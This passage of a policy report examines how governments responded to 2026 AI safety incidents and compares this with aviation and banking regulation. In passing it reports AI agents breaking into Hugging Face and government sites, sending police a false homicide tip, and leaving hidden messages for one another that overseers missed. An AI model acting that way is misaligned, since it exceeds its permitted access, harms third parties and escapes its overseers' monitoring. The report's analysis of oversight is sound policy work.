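The earlier quarrel makes it harder to know why the government acted in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". But revenge alone wouldn't explain why officials had approved most of Anthropic's foreign partners that spring, lifted the order after 18 days and put pressure on OpenAI too. Both disputes are consistent with a government that wanted the final say over how people use powerful models, whether that meant more safeguards or fewer.

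## What have regulators, prosecutors and legislators done after AI safety incidents?

After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, officials and legislators in the United States, Europe and Australia demanded documents, held hearings and went to court. By early December, there was no public record of any of them imposing a fine or ordering that a model be halted or restricted because of those incidents. Governments have issued orders faster when the problem was a chatbot or image tool that ordinary people use.

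An inquiry can force a company to answer questions, but it takes an order to force the company to change what it does. Until a judge rules, a lawsuit is only a request for such an order.

| Case | First public signal | Official action | Highest rung so far | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 20, 2023: a data leak | March 30, 2023 | Halt, then conditions | Privacy notices, a way to object, age checks |
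| Several countries, Grok | Late December 2025: sexualised images | From early January 2026 | Halt in three countries | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
| Canada, ChatGPT | February 2026: a press report | February 2026 | Request to change a policy | Its rules on alerting police |
| California, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026: a watchdog's accusation | None public | None | Nothing known |
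| Florida, OpenAI | April 2025 shooting, then the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Lawsuit June 1, 2026; motion September 28 | Halt requested, no ruling known | Nothing known |
| FTC, OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2026: the Hugging Face attack | Inquiry from summer 2026; subpoenas October 14 | Request for information | Nothing known |
| US Senate, OpenAI | The same | September 2026 | Request for information | Nothing known |
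| Australian parliament, OpenAI | September 2026: news of a breach | A hearing | Request for information | Nothing known |
| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2026: both companies' disclosures | Requests by October 9; more questions November 6 | Request for information | Nothing known |

### Products that governments could block

Italy gave the first such order. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante also thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and no proper way to keep children from using ChatGPT.

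In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to resume service on April 28. It explained its use of data more clearly, gave people a form for objecting to that use and asked users to confirm their age. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The Garante was applying privacy law, its routine work, so it didn't have to judge how dangerous the model was. It could also act under that law before it had finished investigating.

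Grok, xAI's chatbot, drew action from more countries. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, but few people were satisfied. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, and by early February all three countries had restored access.

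Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened one under its online platforms law on January 26. By then X had already restricted Grok twice. Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make such images in late January, so the promises that ended the blocks may have been less reliable than they seemed. Blocking a service gets the company's attention quickly, but someone still has to check what the company does after the block ends.

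Canadian regulators got OpenAI to change its policies without issuing an order. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026 about a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had flagged the alleged killer's account in 2025 but had not told the police. Canadian regulators called for a different approach, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement. A request was enough because the harm was terrible and easy to understand, and the change was a small one for OpenAI.

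### Subpoenas and hearings

The FTC's inquiry is the broadest in Washington. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but the agency confirmed it only on September 30. At that point, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

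On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

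The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC may argue that a company told customers its product was safe when its staff knew otherwise. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may want to go further. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, he suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test ends in a hack. That would cover the Hugging Face incident fairly well, but Hugging Face is a company rather than a misled consumer, so the FTC might have to interpret its powers broadly.

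Ferguson also co-chairs President Donald Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. In early October the force announced that every developer must report incidents immediately and fix them. Curi describes this as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites that month, and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It isn't clear what law supports the force's requirement or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

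Legislators have even weaker tools. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. A Senate committee can summon witnesses and embarrass a company, but it can't halt a test without persuading Congress to pass a law. The same limit applies in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a health department site without permission and parliament held a hearing on the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Hearings can help other overseers because public answers are hard to take back. Neither legislature has publicly got OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

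### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors reviewed the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT, and in April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. On June 1 he sued the company and Sam Altman under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting.

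The case spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By then OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists the restrictions the attorney general wants. The first would forbid OpenAI to develop any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Most of the others concern ChatGPT's users, such as a ban on offering it to minors in Florida and a warning about its risks at every login. He also wants to stop the chatbot from using first-person language.

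The legal test could make the injunction easier to win than it sounds. Anyone seeking an injunction usually has to show that, without one, there will be harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier argues that to get one under this law, Florida need only show that it is likely to win the case. If the court agrees, he would not have to prove that a future model will cause a disaster, which is practically impossible.

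Unusually, much of Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's evidence comes from OpenAI. In his motion, he quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council on September 23 that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the motion says, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier also relies on warnings about losing control of AI from an OpenAI board member, presumably Paul Christiano. Other directors may notice that their frank public statements can be used in lawsuits against their companies.

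*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating. The incidents vary considerably in severity, and most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

The request has bigger problems. A law against deceiving customers is an odd basis for controlling research, and a Florida circuit court would have to halt work that OpenAI does mostly in California. There is also no body whose approval OpenAI could seek, and the organisations that test models today have never had to decide whether a company may build one.

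OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted policies for the whole industry rather than one company. A late-October Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, mentions the motion but no ruling, and none has become public since.

Other states have stayed closer to ordinary consumer protection. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The suit could lead to an order about ChatGPT's design or advertising, but it is much less likely to determine how OpenAI tests an unreleased model.

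### How the EU procedure works

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a series of powers of increasing severity over general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets them out. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, handles most of the work.

1. **Information request.** The Commission demands documents or answers from a developer.
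2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, or the EU's scientific panel raises an alert, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including source code.
3. **Measures.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fines.** These can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*.

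The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access or measures. An information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must also state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer that leaves out an incident risks a fine.

The European Commission does not have to follow the order of the list strictly. Under *Article 93*, it can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as all measures must be. On that wording, the Commission could pull a model from the market without evaluating it first, though a court would probably ask why a milder measure would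 not be enough.

The Commission can also close a case early if a developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk and the Commission makes them binding. A similar bargain ended the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but the EU would settle before withdrawing any model.

### What the Commission has done since August 2

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission privately about the summer's main incidents before going public, according to officials who spoke on July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

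WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the EU AI Office's preference for "technical compliance dialogues" before any formal step. The office also can't yet enforce the rules against some older models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission's first formal requests went to more than 30 AI companies and covered copyright as well as safety. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among those legally required to reply. She also said that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it naturally shouldn't put it on the market, but the Commission has not issued an order to that effect.

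Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday, November 6, this time about the incidents themselves (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. It was still analysing the replies to its first round of questions, which covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on sale. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the office also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

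She said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her account is consistent with what officials said in July if the companies reported their best-known incidents promptly and others late or not at all. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even with a duty to report, developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

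Virkkunen said in November that the Commission always starts with requests and that investigations were a possible next step. By early December, no model evaluation, demand for measures or fine had become public. Some press accounts overstate how far the Commission has gone. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports the October requests as the opening of an investigation.

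Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to legal fights. Even if the Commission wins, it would gain authority over a badly run test only after the test had gone wrong. Under this reading, the Commission would have had no say in June, while OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to let their agents carry on.

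The regulator also would not have known that there was anything to ask about. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But being told that a powerful new model exists gives a regulator no particular reason to suspect that the model's agents are sending each other messages.

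### No known fine under SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and no developer is known to have paid a fine under it. The first prominent accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability, the first time it had done so for a launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

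OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long stretches, which it didn't think this one could. It conceded the wording was ambiguous. In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the release among the reasons to doubt OpenAI's compliance, but no public action had followed. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can.

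That argument depended entirely on what OpenAI had promised, and the law gives developers a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI published the narrower framework that it now uses for SB 53. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older one and found several commitments missing. The older framework required OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reached critical capability. It also provided for outside evaluations, whereas under the newer one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI now skips an outside evaluation, California will find it harder to call that a violation.

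The California attorney general's lawsuit over OpenAI's internal policies alleges conduct close to what SB 53 forbids. It may be the closest the state comes to enforcing the idea behind that law, but the allegation still has to hold up in court. Starting in 2027, the public will learn a little about incidents from yearly summaries that California's emergency-services office must publish with the companies' names removed.

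### Is slow action fair procedure or deference?

One argument for patience is that officials lack information. If companies keep discovering what their own agents did months earlier, a regulator that rushed out an order in August might have aimed it at the wrong problem. The June order against Anthropic, for example, was issued quickly on weak evidence. A subpoena with a deadline is slower, but it produces a record that others can check and a judge can use.

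Expertise is also scarce. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of people who could evaluate such models independently as even smaller. A report he cites, by the policy group Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He compares the office with the Commission's enforcement of its online-platform rules, for which the Commission had more people and years of experience with competition law. Even so, its early proceedings produced no fines in the first year, though it did open formal proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect. The AI Office had not publicly done as much after four months.

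A shortage of expertise explains much less in Washington. The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, and it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model about a day after a Cabinet member heard of a jailbreak. It could not plausibly claim that agents which had broken into dozens of servers were too complicated to act on. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and his executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Pressure from voters doesn't seem to be the reason, since 64% of American adults in a poll cited by CBS News thought AI was developing too fast. The administration's restraint after the summer looks more like a political choice than the result of a staff shortage, though export controls would also have been poorly suited to a research model with no foreign customers.

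The European Commission is harder to accuse of deference, because it evidently found the companies' first answers insufficient and sent more questions. But so far it has only asked the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, criticises the Act's most demanding duties for relying on developers' own declarations and calls for the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. Christoph also notes that the Commission has promised "increased trust" to companies that signed its code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic did. If the AI Office finds the November answers unconvincing and still doesn't evaluate a model, a staff shortage will be a much weaker excuse.

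Officials also had less to stop after the summer's incidents, and this simpler explanation probably matters as much as either of the others. Italy and Indonesia could block a website, but this time the danger lay in tests and training inside the companies, and OpenAI had stopped the worst of those itself before most officials had asked their first question. An order could still have added control over when they restarted. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and no government is known to have had to approve it. Uthmeier's motion is the only action here that would give such a decision to someone other than the company.

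On November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for firmer rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Their calls weaken the excuse that industry would never accept intervention. But a general rule would also bind competitors and apply to future conduct, whereas an order over Hugging Face would apply to OpenAI alone, and OpenAI has shown no enthusiasm for such an order.

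## Do regulators in other industries wait for disaster?

Aviation and banking regulators often find a serious problem long before a disaster. With the Boeing 737 MAX, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, they found the problem but did not use their strongest powers until planes had crashed or depositors had rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators have acted earlier when a company needed permission to proceed or when the evidence was hard to dismiss.

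### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In a *police patrol*, legislators look for problems themselves by sampling what an agency does. With *fire alarms*, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because legislators on patrol spend most of their time on things that are in order, while the people an agency has hurt will search for its mistakes at their own expense. A legislature that seems to neglect oversight may therefore be relying on complaints to tell it when to act.

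The argument works only if outsiders can notice a problem before it becomes a disaster. Passengers can't inspect flight software, and few depositors can judge a bank's bond portfolio. Hugging Face could report OpenAI's agents only because they had already broken in. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, suits harms that are frequent, small and visible. Aviation and banking regulators therefore also run patrols, using inspectors who have a legal right to look inside companies. If those inspectors saw the danger and still waited, ignorance can't fully explain the delay.

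### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By 2016, Boeing employees handled 87% of the 737 MAX's certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Their share included the plans that covered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

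Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the plane, but did not send the FAA certification documents on the changes. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that government auditors thought the employees who did the FAA's checking were not independent enough from Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

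After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the FAA soon learned that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Within eight days of the crash, it sent pilots an emergency reminder of how to respond. On December 3, its engineers estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the Lion Air crash and the second crash, in March 2019.

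Waiting is easier to defend than it looks, because the estimate covered 30 years and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. About 350 aircraft would accumulate roughly 200 aircraft-years by July, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 2%. No official is on record as having done this calculation, but the risk of waiting may have seemed about that low at the time.

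The 2% figure depends heavily on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly. If one in ten would, the figure rises to about 20%. Anyone who knew of the simulator test should have doubted the FAA's assumption, though a single test can't establish the true rate.

The estimate may also not have reached the people who could have grounded the plane. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials knew about them. In February 2019 he briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the crash to them as a "one-off". A draft FAA review that month found that Boeing had broken no rules over MCAS, which left a regulator that acted only on violations without grounds to intervene.

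On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. By March 12, China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the plane, but the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

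The foreign regulators had no better data than the FAA. They seem to have required evidence that the MAX was safe to keep flying, while the FAA waited for evidence that it was unsafe. They also had less at stake, since Boeing is an American company. But none of them had grounded the MAX after the first crash either, so the FAA acted only days later than they did.

Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's account knowing about the second crash. Bahrami defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and regulators rely on them to do certain things. The FAA had some reason to trust its methods, given what the Department of Transportation's inspector general calls an excellent historical safety record. But a long run of success is a poor guide to new software that the regulator has not fully examined.

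### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California held deposits for technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB with a California agency, and its own review lists 31 findings, or written demands that the bank correct a weakness, that were still open when the bank failed. Only seven concerned interest rates or *liquidity*, a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, while many of the others were about computer systems. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued from this pattern that the supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about the wrong risks.

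| Date | What SVB's supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity strong |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, considered a downgrade and put it off |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
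| December 2022 | Told senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| January 2023 | Planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | The bank failed with the memorandum still in draft |

The supervisors therefore had about 16 months between the liquidity findings and the failure. The memorandum they were drafting would have been an informal agreement, a fairly mild step. They never issued a formal order, which the Federal Reserve could have enforced with fines.

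Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that the delay was partly due to pressure they had felt since 2018 to gather more evidence before criticising a bank, although no written rule required this. They put off the downgrade in late 2021 partly because other supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. In 2021 they also told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support them. Officials may not raise a concern if they expect to lose the argument, much like the directors in the research on boards.

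A fixed threshold also held the supervisors back. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. As SVB approached the new threshold, supervisors avoided stepping up their work because senior officials didn't want them to apply the stricter rules early. When SVB crossed it, the new supervisory team started without a plan or enough staff.

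Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in July 2022, so he had an interest in blaming earlier policies. But the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth. It is harder to say whether faster action would have saved SVB, because a memorandum about governance would not have raised the value of its bonds.

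### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, intervened far more often at Credit Suisse, but the bank still suffered a run. According to FINMA's own December 2023 review, it inspected the bank on site 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and demanded 382 improvements, 113 of them over high or critical risks. It also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank over about a decade.

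These proceedings were slow. In March 2021, Credit Suisse froze $10 billion of funds linked to Greensill, a finance company that then collapsed. FINMA did not conclude until February 28, 2023 that the bank had seriously breached its duties. By then customers had pulled out well over 100 billion francs. On March 19, the Swiss authorities arranged Credit Suisse's sale to its rival UBS.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had many mild measures and one or two drastic ones, but little in between. It could not fine banks. It could ban individuals from the industry or withdraw Credit Suisse's licence, but withdrawal would have closed a bank on which much of the Swiss economy relied. In March 2023 it also had a restructuring plan ready that would have imposed losses on bondholders and replaced the management, but the authorities preferred a sale to UBS, which they thought less dangerous for financial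 markets. After the collapse, FINMA asked for the power to fine banks and for rules that would make named managers answerable for particular risks.

FINMA concluded that it had used its legal powers to their limits. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised it for a 2017 concession that had made the bank's capital look stronger. Both judgements can be right, because they can apply to different years. But FINMA made 382 demands of the bank in five years, which suggests that the bank's managers had stopped worrying about the consequences of receiving another.

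### Prompt corrective action

US law takes away some of this discretion. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

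The rules use several ratios. Three compare capital with *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe bonds, and differ in how strictly they define capital. The leverage ratio compares capital with assets that aren't weighted for risk. To stay in a category, a bank has to meet the required level for every ratio. The levels below are current.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
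|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and may not grow freely |
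| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | | | | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must take over or close the bank within 90 days, unless it documents why another course is better |

Judged only on leverage, a bank with $100 billion of assets and $4.5 billion of capital is adequately capitalised. If it loses $1 billion, its leverage ratio drops to about 3.5% and it must write a plan. Losing another $1 billion takes the ratio to about 2.6%, and the regulator must take stronger action. A further $600 million loss takes it to just under 2%, and the 90 days begin. A bad quarter could therefore take the bank from adequately capitalised to closure, with total losses of 2.6% of its assets.

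The evidence on whether bank regulators step in early enough is mostly discouraging. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rules on prompt corrective action. Every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it. The auditors attributed this to the rules' reliance on capital, a lagging measure that falls only once a bank has recognised its losses.

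The rules never applied to SVB because it remained well capitalised on paper until the run. Its supervisors rated its capital satisfactory in August 2022. By the end of that year its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as all its shareholders' equity, but accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it says it will hold the bonds until they are repaid.

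Looking only at failed banks misses the rules' successes, because a bank that raises money to stay above a threshold never appears among the failures. Aggarwal and Jacques found in 2001 that after the law passed, weaker banks had increased their capital without taking offsetting risks. A preset trigger can therefore be useful even when the regulator rarely has to act on it, if it measures the right thing.

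### When regulators acted earlier

The FAA acted much faster on another Boeing plane, the 787. In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a smoking battery forced a second 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the model that day, though nobody had died. Boeing redesigned the battery installation, and flights resumed after about three months.

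Investigators had the 787's burnt batteries to examine, and nobody could blame the pilots. Only about 50 of the planes were in service, so grounding them cost far less than grounding the 737 MAX would have, and two Japanese airlines had already parked theirs. The grounding was still a response to two near misses rather than to a forecast. The House committee's staff point out that investigators later found inadequate testing and lax FAA oversight behind the battery's approval, so the agency's routine oversight had missed the problem before the batteries failed.

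An earlier case came closer to foresight. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought there was too little safety data. The law barred the company from selling the drug until its application was complete, so she kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It affected about 10,000 children worldwide but only a small number in the United States, mostly through samples the company had given doctors to try.

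Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she began reviewing thalidomide. She didn't need to, because the company had to satisfy her that the drug was safe. If the FDA had needed to show that it was dangerous, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

Her power came from a law that Congress passed in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. Prompt corrective action likewise followed the savings and loan collapse. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire stock exchanges for stopping trade automatically when prices fall by a preset amount, but American exchanges adopted that rule after the crash of October 1987. In these industries, early intervention has mostly meant preventing a repeat of an earlier disaster. Banking supervision is one exception. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that it began by agreement among banks before any statute required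 it.

### What separates early action from late

| Case | What the regulator had before the worst harm | Who had to make the case | When it used its strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One crash and an estimate of 15 more | The regulator | After the second crash |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Liquidity findings 16 months earlier | The regulator | After the run |
| Credit Suisse | Hundreds of demands for improvement | The regulator | Never, because the authorities arranged a sale |
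| Boeing 787 | Two battery failures in nine days | The regulator, with physical evidence | Before any death |
| Thalidomide | Thin data from the manufacturer | The company | Before any sale |

Who bears the burden of proof seems to matter most. When nobody is sure, the side that has to prove its case loses, and for a product already in use that is usually the regulator. Five cases chosen because they are famous can't establish this. Regulators who don't have to prove their case also make mistakes, such as keeping a good drug from patients for years, but these attract less attention.

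Regulators also find it harder to act when acting would cause more disruption. Grounding 50 planes is easier than grounding 387, and each month of waiting added to the number of Boeing 737 MAX jets that a grounding would idle. A regulator with a usable intermediate measure can act on weaker evidence, which FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, largely could not do. Preset triggers help overcome officials' reluctance, but only if the measure they track changes before the harm occurs, and Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did not change in time.

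More inspection would not have been enough in any of the three cases where regulators acted late. The FAA's engineers calculated an alarming figure, and SVB's supervisors wrote a memo about the bank's weakest point. Someone with the authority to order a stop also had to receive the warning and be expected to respond to it.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Regulators have few past AI failures from which to estimate risk. The FAA could estimate a crash rate, however badly, because it knew how many planes would fly and had decades of experience with how pilots respond. Nobody has comparable data on how often a capable model will break out of a test or help with a successful attack, so an AI regulator making a similar estimate would have to calculate it from guesses.

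AI also has no agreed measure that could serve the purpose capital serves in bank regulation. Banks had argued about their measure for decades before 1991, and SVB's capital level still didn't trigger intervention before it failed. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are the nearest equivalent, but they show what a model can do rather than how close a company is to losing control of it, and the developer usually writes the test.

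AI overseers may also have less time to act than bank regulators. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on May 12, 2026, and broke into Hugging Face 60 days later. Banking law gives a regulator 90 days to close a failing bank. If an AI overseer took 16 months to move from findings to a draft memorandum, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

In other respects, an AI overseer's job is easier than a bank supervisor's. Bank supervisors have to be discreet, because news that they are worried can start the run they are trying to prevent. A warning about a model doesn't make the model more dangerous, unless it tells attackers what to try. Stopping a model is also simpler. Anthropic took two models offline within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, and restored them without having to repair anything in customers' hands. A mistaken week-long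 halt costs the developer money and inconveniences its customers, but it is much less harmful than wrongly closing a bank.

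## Can outside intervention be made to come before harm?

To act before anyone is hurt, an overseer has to learn of a danger in time and be able to stop the work. Most of the designs proposed in autumn 2026 meet only one of these conditions. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would see a great deal but could not stop the work. Under California's proposals, state officials could shut down a dangerous model, but they would usually depend on the developer to tell them something was wrong.

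| Design | Who decides on a stop | On what evidence | For how long | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, as promised | The developer's managers | Whatever persuades them | As long as they like | No need |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | The supervisor | Left open | Briefly, unless an independent body extends it | A fast appeal |
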